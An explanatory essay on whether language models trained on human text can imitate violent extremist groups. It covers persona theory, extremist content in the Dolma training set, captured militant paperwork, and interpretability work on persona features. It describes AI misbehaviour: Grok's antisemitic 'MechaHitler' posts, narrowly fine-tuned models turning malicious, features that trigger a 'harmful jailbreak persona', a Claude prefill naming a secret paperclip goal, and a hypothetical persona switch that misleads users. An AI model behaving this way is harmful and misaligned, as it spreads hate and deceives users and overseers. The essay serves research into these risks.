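# Can an AI trained on human text emulate any human behaviour, including that of violent and extremist groups?

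## The claim, and four things "emulate" can mean

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and writes by repeating that prediction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on language models. People wrote most of the text these models are trained on, and they leave writing behind in nearly everything they do, including consoling, bargaining, hating, recruiting, giving orders and killing. People often infer that a model trained on enough of this text could take on any human pattern of behaviour, including the conduct of a violent extremist group.

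### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that a model trained on human text can do anything humans do, alone or in groups. The weak form is that if the training data records a behaviour well, the model can write convincingly in the voice of somebody who behaves that way. The weak claim does not cover behaviour that nobody wrote down, actions other than writing, or the behaviour of groups, so a reader can consistently accept it and reject the strong claim.

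Published statements mostly fall somewhere between the two. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, write in *The Persona Selection Model* that early training leaves models "capable of simulating diverse personas", drawn from real people, fictional characters and other AI systems. A persona is a character, with traits, aims and a manner of speech, that a model can represent and write as. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He holds that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from human text, and he thinks it possible that training could produce personalities that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. He also comes nearest to the group form of the claim when he imagines millions of copies of a very capable model working together as an "AI country", and compares the danger with that from Nazi Germany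 or the Soviet Union. But this is a thought experiment about power and unknown goals, not evidence that models reproduce the way a state or a militia organises itself.

The most exact argument for the strong claim comes from Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, who want models to stand in for human users in experiments. Let *c* be a conversation so far, *u* the next thing a person writes, and *z* that person's unstated condition: emotions, beliefs, goals. The true distribution of human utterances is then a mixture over all the people who might be speaking:

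$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz$$

In words, the context makes some kinds of speaker more likely than others, and each kind of speaker has their own likely next line. Nobody labels *z* in the training data. Training pushes the model to give high probability to whatever the human author wrote next, which amounts to shrinking the gap between the model's distribution and the corpus's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With representative data, sufficient scale and training that runs to convergence, the model's distribution approaches that of all human writing, including the writing of militants.

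Each of those conditions can fail. Text is a poor sample of conduct that people take care to hide. Because *u* is an utterance, the argument also covers only what people write next, not what they do over the following month. Even if we accept the whole argument, it establishes only a very broad version of the weak claim.

### How developers make a model

The claim can be true at one stage of a model's development and false at another. Developers first collect text from across the internet and clean it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this step often includes filters that reduce harmful content. Next comes pre-training, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict this text over weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model, which has no fixed character and continues whatever text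 it is given, whether a sermon or a quarrel on a web forum.

Post-training then makes one persona, the Assistant, the model's default in conversations with users. Developers train the base model on examples of good answers, and afterwards reward better answers and penalise worse ones. A base model can already play a rough version of the Assistant when given sample dialogues, which post-training makes unnecessary. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers placed fourteen sample dialogues with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most probable continuation was another helpful reply.

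Two further steps are optional. The first is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Outsiders can also do this if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second is turning the model into an agent. Developers give it tools, a memory and a task, and it then acts over many steps with little human help.

The split between base training and post-training is public for one family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that their larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days of base training, most of it spent on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then about 9 days of post-training. Post-training has more influence than its share of the time suggests, because it changes how the model answers in every ordinary conversation. The Olmo team also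 made several quite different models from the same kind of base, including one that reasons at length before it answers and another that replies directly. The team deliberately put instructions and worked-out reasoning into the later part of base training, so even the base model was not trained purely on human prose.

Kang and colleagues measured how far post-training moves a model from human writing. They tested the base and post-trained versions of seven open models on five collections of conversations. The base models assigned human replies about the same probability as their own, while the post-trained versions assigned very high probability to their own replies and much less to human ones. So a result about base models does not carry over to the Assistant that most people meet, or vice versa. Because a few developers publish the model after each stage, researchers can now look for the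 stage at which a change arises. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

### Four grades of emulation

"Emulate" can mean at least four things, and an invented example helps distinguish them. The Ostrel Front is an armed group of a few hundred people in a fictional border province. It has a commander, a council that settles quarrels, fundraisers, and members who have begun to have doubts. A recruiter called Pell looks for lonely young men and offers them a sense of family and a common enemy.

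The lowest grade is describing. A user asks why anybody listens to Pell, and the model explains that he offers belonging well before he offers doctrine. A good journalist could write the same paragraph. Recognising extremist text is a similar ability, and models do it unevenly. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) had four open models search a sample of 200,000 training documents for extremist speech, and the sample did contain some. They tried three definitions of extremism separately and then together. One model, Llama 3.3, picked out more documents under a single definition than under the combined one, even though the combined definition should have covered at least as many.

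The next grade is voicing, in which the model writes as Pell in the first person. A model that describes him well may still fail here and produce a film villain with menace but no charm. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports a harmless example of the same gap. From 143 words of a new article, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B correctly named the journalist who wrote it, but it imitated the journalist poorly when it continued the piece. The description "a recruiter for an armed group" also fits many men. As Kang and colleagues point out, a short list of traits never picks out an individual, so two runs from the same description may well produce two Pells with different pasts and grievances, and neither would be wrong. If the user wants one particular man, the context has to contain much more about him.

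Acting out, in which the model runs as an agent and pursues Pell's aims over weeks, is harder still. It would have to keep track of what he promised and to whom, hold to his purpose when that requires sacrifice, and change course when someone stops answering, all as Pell would. A model can write a flawless speech for him and, days later, have lost track of his aims or reverted to the Assistant's patient helpfulness. Length alone used to be enough to defeat the imitation. In an early experiment with machine-written propaganda, published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, the model produced convincing short stories and insults, but longer texts needed more human repair. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Kang and colleagues warn that even recent base models may lose track of a speaker's inner state, such as his long-term intentions, over a long context.

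At the last grade, the model answers as Pell though nobody has asked it to. A user wants help with a letter to a landlord, and the reply comes in the voice of a man who divides the world into the Front and its enemies. The nearest public case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 July 2025 its account on the social network X began to post antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, and over about 16 hours it began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that had added instructions to the bot's context, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The instructions did not ask for a Nazi persona, but Understanding AI notes that users baited the bot and that it could see the attention its worst posts attracted. It also notes that the Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change in this way. Grok is therefore only a partial case,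 because the context contributed to the persona even though it was unintended.

The Grok episode also shows that the four grades do not quite form a single scale. Describing, voicing and acting out differ in how much of the behaviour the model produces, while the fourth grade differs in who started it. Grok's posts were voicing that nobody at xAI had requested, and they followed no long plan. Conversely, a model could act out a plan for weeks on instruction and return to the Assistant when the instruction ends.

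People disagree sharply about what goes on inside the model, but none of these definitions depends on it. On one view, which Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the network is a neutral engine that runs characters and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes the second view. It argues that a model which predicts drunk people need not be drunk, any more than an actress who plays them, but it grants that there are "many behaviors, both good and evil, that an LLM can exhibit". Since all sides expect models to display such behaviour, the first three grades don't require settling the disagreement. It matters more for the fourth, because knowing the Assistant's character should be enough to predict what a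 model does unasked if the network is neutral, but may not be if there is something behind the mask.

### The claim as a chain of premises

The strong claim needs six things to be true together, and they concern different grades.

1. The data records the behaviour. This premise concerns all four grades, but they need different records. News reports about the Ostrel Front are enough for describing it. Voicing Pell calls for text by people like him, and acting as he does calls for some trace of how such men decide, wait and fail, which they have good reason not to publish.

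2. Prediction learns it. A behaviour can be present in the data and still leave little mark on the model. The premise concerns describing and voicing most directly, because the training objective rewards the next words. For acting out, the model must also have picked up what lies behind the words, such as an aim that persists from one conversation to the next.

3. Something can call it up. For voicing and acting out, this is a context: a request, a long backstory, a sample of someone's writing. At the fourth grade there is no request, so the cause has to be something else, such as an instruction with unforeseen effects (as at xAI) or a round of fine-tuning.

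4. The result is faithful. Fidelity, the closeness of the match to the people imitated, concerns voicing and acting out above all; in a description it comes down to accuracy. It depends on ability as well as on data. Marks and colleagues compare the model with a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C. His characters will make that mistake whether or not he means them to.

5. Later training leaves it reachable. A behaviour is reachable if some context or some further training would bring the given model to show it. Post-training can make Pell rare in ordinary use without removing him, and then voicing and acting out remain possible for anyone who finds the right context or retrains the model. For the fourth grade the premise has a different role, because post-training is what sets the default in the first place.

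6. Individual characters combine into group conduct. This concerns acting out, and it goes beyond Pell. One model can write a scene in which the council argues and the commander decides. Several agents that actually divide the work, obey, keep secrets and deal with a member who wants to leave would be doing something that no single character does.

The strong claim fails if any one of the six premises fails for even one human behaviour, because it covers "any" behaviour. The weak claim takes the first premise for granted and needs only the second and third, enough of the fourth to make the voice convincing and, for a post-trained model, the fifth.

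An imitation can be dangerous without being accurate. A crude Pell who gets his slang and history wrong fails the fourth premise, but he might still win over a lonely reader. Understanding AI makes the same point about Grok, arguing that whether the bot was only playing a part hardly matters if what it does causes harm.

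## What the training data records of extremist and violent conduct

The first premise of the strong claim is that the training data records the behaviour. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models, because the companies disclose little about their data. The main evidence therefore comes from Dolma, an open collection that Nikolaev and Mattheis searched for extremist text.

### What Dolma contains

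The Allen Institute for AI built the Dolma dataset to train its OLMo models. It holds about three trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024). About 3.7 billion are web pages and 377 million are Reddit posts. The rest is mostly computer code and scholarly papers, with some encyclopaedia articles and about 56,000 books. Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models were trained on the same documents, since most of Dolma comes from web crawls that other developers also use.

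Dolma's makers filtered the collection before anyone searched it for extremism, so a search finds only the text that remained. They kept only English text and used a classifier to delete web-page sentences that it scored as hateful or sexually explicit. A strict setting would have removed roughly a third of the text. They needed the volume, so they chose a lenient setting that removed 5.5 to 7.3 per cent. They also left out 26,123 banned or sexually explicit Reddit forums, along with posts that moderators had taken down, short comments and comments with fewer than three votes.

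Dolma's makers also stored each Reddit post and comment as a separate document, because small test models did better that way than with whole threads. If one user gradually persuades another over a thread, a model trained on Dolma is given their comments as unrelated documents.

### Three definitions of extremism

How much extremist text a search finds depends on how extremism is defined. Nikolaev and Mattheis used three lightly adapted definitions. The first, from the UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*, covers the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to make it easier for others to do either.

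*Extremism* (Berger, 2018) defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks to genocide. States can also be extremist, and Berger gives the example of the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the United States. Ordinary political competition does not qualify, because a party can win an election without persecuting anybody.

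The remaining definition, by the terrorism researcher Alex Schmid, lists traits such as intolerance, refusal to compromise and a preference for violence over persuasion. It also places extremists outside the moderate mainstream of a democratic society. Schmid (2013) argues in *Radicalisation, De-Radicalisation, Counter-Radicalisation* that we can judge extremism only against the mainstream thought of a given period. A pamphlet that defended segregation when most of its readers supported it would therefore be extremist under Berger's definition, but perhaps not under Schmid's.

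All three are hard to apply to a page of text with no known author. Under the UK guidance, officials should look first for intention and then for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances within six months. Nikolaev and Mattheis instead told their classifiers to use only the document's content, ignoring its source and author. Their study therefore measures how much text reads as extremist, whatever the writer meant. This is reasonable for a study of training data, because a model is often trained on little more than the text itself.

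### What the search found

The 200,000 documents were a random sample of Dolma. The four open models searched the sample, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then rechecked every document that any of them had flagged. The table gives the number of documents flagged, with the number GPT-4o mini confirmed in parentheses.

| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK government | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
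| Qwen 2.5 | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

Under the combined definition, the four models' counts differed by a factor of more than three before the recheck and by less than a third after it. Some of the agreement after the recheck is probably artificial, because the same model did all the rechecking. The choice between Schmid's definition and the UK government's made little practical difference. Gemma 4 flagged 195 documents under the UK definition, and it also flagged 154 of them under Schmid's.

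Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. Only ten of the 30 were extremist. Nine of those were right-wing, and two of them openly called for violence. The tenth was left-wing and contained a long, detailed narrative of radicalisation. Another six texts expressed hatred of some group but had no extremist narrative. Four were news articles, and four were violent or fiercely partisan without being extremist. Four more were political discussions from outside the English-speaking and European world, which Mattheis could not judge without more context. Of the last two, one tried to make extreme ideas seem normal and the other argued against extremism.

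The hit rate was five in ten with the UK government's definition, three in ten with Schmid's and two in ten with Berger's. Berger's definition, which emphasises hostility between groups, brought in most of the plain hate speech.

### How common extremist text is

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about 100 of the 200,000 documents, or one in 2,000, contain extremist narratives or hate speech. They assume that roughly half of the confirmed documents are what they seem, which fits the 30 texts only if the six examples of hate speech are counted, making 16. At that rate, the roughly five billion documents in Dolma that are not code would include 2.5 million such documents. They conclude more cautiously that even if they have overcounted tenfold, hundreds of thousands of harmful documents remain.

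For extremist text alone, the right share is ten of the 30 texts. Applying it to the 217 documents that Gemma 4 flagged under the combined definition and GPT-4o mini confirmed gives about 72 documents, or roughly one in 2,800. The one-third share is imprecise because it comes from only 30 texts. If we treat them as a simple random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 to 51 per cent, or 41 to 111 documents. Soldaini and colleagues' table also implies slightly fewer documents in Dolma, about 4.2 billion without code. On these figures, Dolma would contain around 1.5 million extremist documents, or 150,000 if that is a tenfold overcount. The correction lowers the headline estimate considerably, but Dolma would still contain a large number of extremist documents, even though they are a small share of the total.

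Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate of 100 a lower bound because they had no practical way to recheck the documents that the classifiers had rejected, and any extremist text among those would raise the total. But they estimated the share of false alarms from 30 texts, so it could be too low by chance. In that case, the flagged documents would include fewer extremist ones than estimated. "Lower bound" is therefore a fair description of the search method, but 100 is not a guaranteed minimum.

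None of the 30 texts was jihadist, and only one, a news story, was about jihadists. Nikolaev and Mattheis offer two explanations. Online platforms may remove jihadist material more thoroughly, because the official lists of banned terrorist organisations that guide them consist largely of jihadist groups. Or the websites Dolma draws on may happen to contain little of it. Dolma's restriction to English may also contribute, since many jihadist groups write mainly in other languages. Chance could account for some of the result too. If one extremist text in ten were jihadist, a random set of ten such texts would contain none about 35 per cent of the time. The result suggests that jihadist text is less common than right-wing text in Dolma, but does not show that it is missing.

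The extremist and hateful texts that Mattheis identified each came from a different website, and most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one document to the whole sample. A developer could not exclude most of this material by blocking a few addresses, although Kiwi Farms, a notorious discussion board, supplied five documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove such text or keep it with added context.

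### Writing by extremists and writing about them

Web pages that discuss hate and violence far outnumber those that promote them. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label three million web pages, a third of them from the raw web archive Common Crawl and the rest from two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb. Between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of the pages promoted hate or violence. Pages that reported on it, criticised it or taught about it made up 1.2 per cent of the raw archive, 2.8 per cent of C4 and 3.5 per cent of FineWeb. For each page that promoted hate or violence, roughly six to twelve discussed it, and the ratio was higher in the filtered collections, which contain more news.

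These figures are rough because the labelling method often confused the two kinds of page. On a test set that experts labelled, it identified only 61 per cent of the pages promoting hate or violence, and 27 per cent of the pages it put in that class did not belong there. Mendu and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to news reports that repeat hateful statements without endorsing them. Their category is also much broader than extremism, which helps explain why the share they report is several times the one Nikolaev and Mattheis report.

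This imbalance makes it easier for a model to describe extremists than to write in their voice. If the Ostrel Front existed, the training data would probably contain many more accounts of recruiters like Pell than messages written by them. There are also several kinds of account, and each distorts in different ways.

Members and sympathisers speak for themselves mainly in propaganda and forum posts. Propaganda is shaped by its purpose. As Long War Journal's *Harmonizing al Qaeda* (2006) points out, the public statements of al-Qa'ida's leaders served to shore up support among their followers, so those statements are a poor guide to what the leaders doubted or disagreed about. Forum posts are less polished, but many of their writers will never join a group. A model that learns from such posts learns how sympathisers talk to each other, which may differ a good deal from how a recruiter talks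 to a stranger.

News and court reports are stronger on events, such as who attacked whom, who gave the order, and what sentence followed. Trials can also make private messages and testimony public. But these reports mostly concern people who were caught, and lawyers select the evidence to prove a charge. A recruiter who worked quietly for ten years and never faced trial may not appear in them at all.

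Dolma includes about 39 million academic papers, so a model trained on it will have been trained on many scholarly attempts to explain why people join and leave extremist groups. In his review of radicalisation research, Schmid finds that most results rest on small samples and a few case studies, which casts doubt on the quality of these explanations. He also notes that this literature is mostly about Islamist extremism. If the pattern in Mattheis's small sample holds, a model trained on Dolma may learn about jihadists mainly from what outsiders write about them, and about the English-speaking far right more from its own words.

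Memoirs by former members and novels come closest to recording what a person thought while acting. Dolma contains few modern ones, because its books come from Project Gutenberg, a library of works out of copyright. Its developers avoided Books3, a collection of copyrighted books at the centre of several lawsuits, though the first LLaMA model was trained on it. Other models may therefore have been trained on many more modern memoirs and novels. Both genres have biases. A memoirist has usually left the group and explains earlier choices in light of leaving. A novelist may never have met a militant and may have borrowed the character from other novels.

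### What armed groups write for themselves

Armed groups also produce paperwork, and some of it has reached the public. The United States keeps captured al-Qa'ida papers in a classified database called Harmony. In 2006 the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the West Point military academy, published 28 of them, out of thousands according to OODA Loop's *Curious DOCEX Revelation*. The papers listed with the Center's *Harmony and Disharmony* include bylaws, job descriptions, a staffing review and an outline of the purposes of the military, political, financial and information committees. One document is an employment contract that, according to Time's *Wanted*, required loyalty and set out salary, sick days and holidays, with extra pay for each wife.

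These papers record conflict as well as routine. The Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda crosses the Ts in 'terrorist'* sums them up as showing an organisation "obsessed with paperwork and penny-pinching" and prone to feuds. A later report in the Harmony series, by Brown and his colleagues, uses internal communications to trace a split between planners, who wanted an effective guerrilla organisation, and a rival faction of propagandists. The Combating Terrorism Center explains such quarrels with agency theory, the study of what happens when people who delegate work want different things from those who carry it out. Leaders of a secret group need members to use violence for particular political ends, but members have their own aims and leaders often cannot see what members are doing.

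The Islamic State left more documents. Rukmini Callimachi, then a journalist at the New York Times, led a team that gathered more than 15,000 pages of its internal documents in Iraq, and George Washington University began to publish them as the ISIS Files in 2020. Most of the first batch concerned property and finance, with only a few documents on ideology or terrorism, according to The National Interest's *What Was ISIS's Real Estate Market Like?* Even the papers of the department for soldiers are largely supply requests and notebooks of basic military and religious teaching, according to HSToday. The group also recorded its efforts to discipline members over doctrine. The Middle East Forum's *Internal Report on Extremism in the Islamic State* translates a report in which the group condemned some of its own members as extremists, and the translator notes how often the report links the problem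 to foreigners.

These papers record how such groups administer themselves and, in part, how they keep order, so a model could learn about the groups from more than their propaganda. The studies of training data described above don't show how much of this material reaches a training corpus, because none of them looked for it. The vast majority of the ISIS Files are in Arabic, according to George Washington University, so an English-only corpus would contain at most translations and commentary. Even the whole published set is tiny compared with billions of web pages.

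The selection of documents may also mislead. CBS News reported at the time that West Point received its 28 documents for a study of al-Qa'ida's vulnerabilities, and a selection made for that purpose could easily contain more quarrels than a typical month's correspondence. A written rule also doesn't show that anyone followed it. The employment contract shows how much leave a fighter was due, but not whether his commander ever let him take it.

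### What never becomes text

Speech is better recorded than conduct because posting something online also records it. When Pell posts an appeal on a forum, a web crawler can copy all of it. When he spends an afternoon with a nervous recruit, nothing reaches the training data unless somebody writes about it later. That account will leave out most of the afternoon, and writers tend to include what is unusual. One attack can produce thousands of articles, while the months of waiting before it may produce none, even though militants spend far more time waiting than attacking.

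Even Pell finds some of what he does hard to put into words. He can tell when a young man is about to change his mind, and he knows when to stop talking. People learn this kind of skill, called tacit skill, through practice and correction, and they usually explain it badly. Pell might write down a few maxims for other recruiters, but they would leave out most of the small judgements that make him good at recruiting.

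Records of bodily experience have a similar problem. War memoirs and novels often describe fear, hunger and exhaustion, so a model has plenty of material on how people describe them. It has much less on how they change a decision at the time, because few people record their decisions while they are frightened. Someone who writes about a choice years later may give reasons for it that mattered less than lack of sleep.

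Deliberation is missing for a different reason. Members of an armed group who expect informers or surveillance want no record of their deliberations, so they have good cause to talk face to face and keep no minutes. Several of the Harmony documents are letters, which people mostly write when they are apart. If the Ostrel Front's council always met in one kitchen, its decisions might leave no written record, and a historian would have to reconstruct them from what the members did next.

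Some people never write at all, because they cannot read, die young or do not want to explain themselves. A man who joins the Front, loses faith in it and goes home to drive a lorry is unlikely to publish a memoir, so accounts of leaving come mainly from people who were willing to talk about it. Dolma also excludes Reddit comments below a minimum length, which would have removed a two-line comment in which he admitted his doubts.

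## How predicting text teaches a model many characters

A model has only the words in its training documents to learn from, and writers rarely state what they believe or want. Even so, predicting those words is usually thought to teach a model more about militants than their vocabulary, because people's beliefs and aims affect what they write next, and a model that keeps track of them makes better predictions.

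### Why prediction rewards tracking the writer

Suppose the commander of the Ostrel Front gives a speech, and the model has to predict what follows the words "Tomorrow we will". Thousands of continuations are grammatical, but far fewer are likely if the earlier paragraphs suggest that he expects the government to fall soon and wants to stop his men from deserting before it does. Because training adjusts the network in whatever way reduces its prediction errors, training favours a network that extracts this kind of information early in the speech and uses it later.

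Predicting a quarrel demands more of a model, because the speakers know different things. If the Front's treasurer has hidden a loss that the commander hasn't discovered, the treasurer's next line will probably be evasive and the commander's will not. A model that gave every character the same beliefs would predict both lines badly. Marks and colleagues give an example from a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm one.

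In a forum thread, the writer's manner also helps predict what they will write next. Someone who has mocked two earlier posters in lower-case letters will probably mock the next one the same way. This pattern is less useful for training a model on the Dolma dataset, because Dolma splits threads into single comments.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the effect with a toy encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, and another third believe a different set, B. The rest, whom Andreas calls O-type authors, believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles.

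Inferring the type of author helps a model predict the next statement. Suppose that the two sets are the same size and do not overlap, and that an article opens with five statements from set A. An A-type author always opens that way, while an O-type author does so one time in 32. The probability that the author is A-type is therefore 32/33, and the next statement will come from set A about 98 per cent of the time. A model that ignored authorship would put the chance at 50 per cent.

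The trained network learned to infer the author. Of the articles it generated, 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent a B-type author, and 36 per cent only an O-type author. Andreas could identify the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. Much higher accuracy would be impossible under the assumptions above, with one token per statement, because one O-type article in 16 opens with five statements from the same set. Andreas could also control the network's output. When he set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

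The network as a whole had no consistent view of its toy world, since one article contradicted the next. A corpus that contains text by both militants and their victims should have a similar effect. The model does not learn the average of their opinions, because that average would predict neither side's next sentence well.

Real authors have more than a list of beliefs, so Andreas describes them with a chain. A person with beliefs *B* and desires *D* forms an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance *U*:

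$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

The training data contains only utterances (*U*). Andreas claims that models still sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next.

He supports this with experiments on real text. Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The value of a single unit in the network predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable, and when the researchers set that value high or low, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Li and colleagues changed a model's internal representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour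 it out.

A reviewer's opinion of a product is much simpler than a recruiter's motives. Andreas describes these findings as narrow slices of belief and intention, and the models of the time often became inconsistent within a paragraph. One model wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before his mother died, and then that she always used to make it for him. Current models rarely make such crude mistakes, but learning a person's hidden long-term aim still improves a model's predictions less than learning how that person talks. Most next words depend on grammar, topic and tone, and the hidden aim changes only a few of them.

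### From simulators to the persona selection model

The pseudonymous researcher janus proposed terms for these ideas in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which calls the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student who sits an exam, but if she fails, the result is evidence about her knowledge, not about physics. Similarly, a bloodthirsty speech by the Front's commander is evidence about the character that the context has set up, not evidence that the network is bloodthirsty, since the same network would write his opponent's reply just as readily.

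Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis says that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate characters with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. If this is right, the objective of prediction makes a recruiter like Pell no harder to simulate than a nurse. The difficulty depends on the data and on how complicated each character is. The thesis is about what a good predictor could do, but janus leaves open whether training really produces a network optimised only for prediction.

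Marks and colleagues developed the idea into the persona selection model. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the persona users mainly interact with.

Only the first of these concerns the range of characters a model can learn. Some odd behaviour supports it. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They think post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this, but the paperclip goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The persona selection model explains such findings well, but most of them were already known when its proponents set it out, so they are weaker evidence for it than successful predictions would be.

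Marks and colleagues do not know how fully characters explain a network's behaviour, because the network might also pursue goals that belong to no character. For example, post-training might add a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might simply switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. This would mislead the user even though neither character had lied.

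They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability puzzle and a very harmful request. The model wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88 per cent of the time, and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model stayed near 50 per cent. The difference is hard to explain if the network is purely a predictor. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may influence what it writes for other characters. Such an influence could also make a post-trained model's Pell milder than the base model's.

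Developers are doing more post-training, which gives a network more opportunity to learn goals that no character in the data had. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible that this will make their account of AI behaviour less accurate, though they saw no sign of it during 2025.

### Harmful traits inside the network

Researchers can also look for characters inside the network. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers usually find one by averaging the activations over replies that show the trait and subtracting the average over replies that do not.

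According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found such vectors in 2025 for several traits, including evil, sycophancy (flattering the user) and a tendency to make things up. The vectors both accompany and cause the behaviour. Instructions, examples in the context and further training can all strengthen or weaken a trait along the same vector. This suggests that asking a model to play an evil character and training it to be one use the same mechanism.

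Chen and colleagues also broke the vector for evil down into narrower features, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a very large number of such features, only a few of which are active at once. The features that make up "evil" are also active on pre-training text that illustrates the same concepts. A model can therefore write characters who are bad in different ways, such as Pell, who would need a lot of manipulation and very few insults.

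Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched 2.1 million features in OpenAI's GPT-4o and picked out the ten that most strongly controlled malicious behaviour. When they strengthened one of these, which they call the toxic persona, the ordinary GPT-4o gave malicious answers. They also weakened it in versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow fine-tuning (emergent misalignment), and those versions largely stopped behaving maliciously. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

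Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of search in four open models. They picked 126 features that looked relevant, and 25 of them produced harmful answers when strengthened. Randomly chosen features almost never did. The table shows the strongest feature in each model and the highest share of harmful answers it produced while the text stayed coherent. When no feature was strengthened, the share was below half a per cent.

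| Model | Strongest feature | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

A jailbreak is an attempt to get round a model's restrictions. The Gemma 3 feature made the model present itself as a "harmful assistant" with cruel plans. Other features were more political. One in Gemma 2 produced declarations that the whole world should worship the speaker, and another produced rhetoric calling on people to mobilise together.

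Vetter and colleagues then looked for text that these features might come from. They ran a million web documents from a newer version of Dolma through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents were mostly blogs and opinion posts about politics or morality, along with fan pages about fictional characters. Villains and domination came up repeatedly. Some documents were reports by vigilantes who described the harm they did as self-defence, which is close to how extremists justify violence under Berger's definition. But this is only a correlation. The four models' actual training data is not public, and nobody has retrained the models without such documents to see whether the features disappear.

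Marks and colleagues warn that this line of research may overstate how much of a post-trained model comes from pre-training. Representations that a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it learns later, in which case researchers will find more of them. The choice of tools could add to this bias. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their autoencoder on pre-training data, so it was more likely to find concepts that occur there. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model, but that figure is too low if new representations are harder to detect.

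The traits in these experiments also differ from extremism. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines an evil persona as one that seeks to hurt people out of malice and takes satisfaction in their pain. Few members of the Ostrel Front would fit that description. A man who believes that his people can survive only by driving out their neighbours may be gentle at home and regret the violence. The features for propaganda and mobilisation come closer to describing him than the evil vector does. We have good evidence that models represent malice and manipulation, but much less about how they represent devotion to a violent cause.

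### Combinations that never occurred in the data

A model can write as Pell even though he is invented and no training document describes him. *Simulators* explains this by systematicity, the property of language that lets people combine familiar words into sentences with new meanings. A model that learns to predict language has to learn how the parts combine, and most prompts that produce coherent text never appeared in its training data. A model can also combine traits into new characters, so one that has learned from recruiters, shy people and beekeepers can write a shy recruiter who keeps bees.

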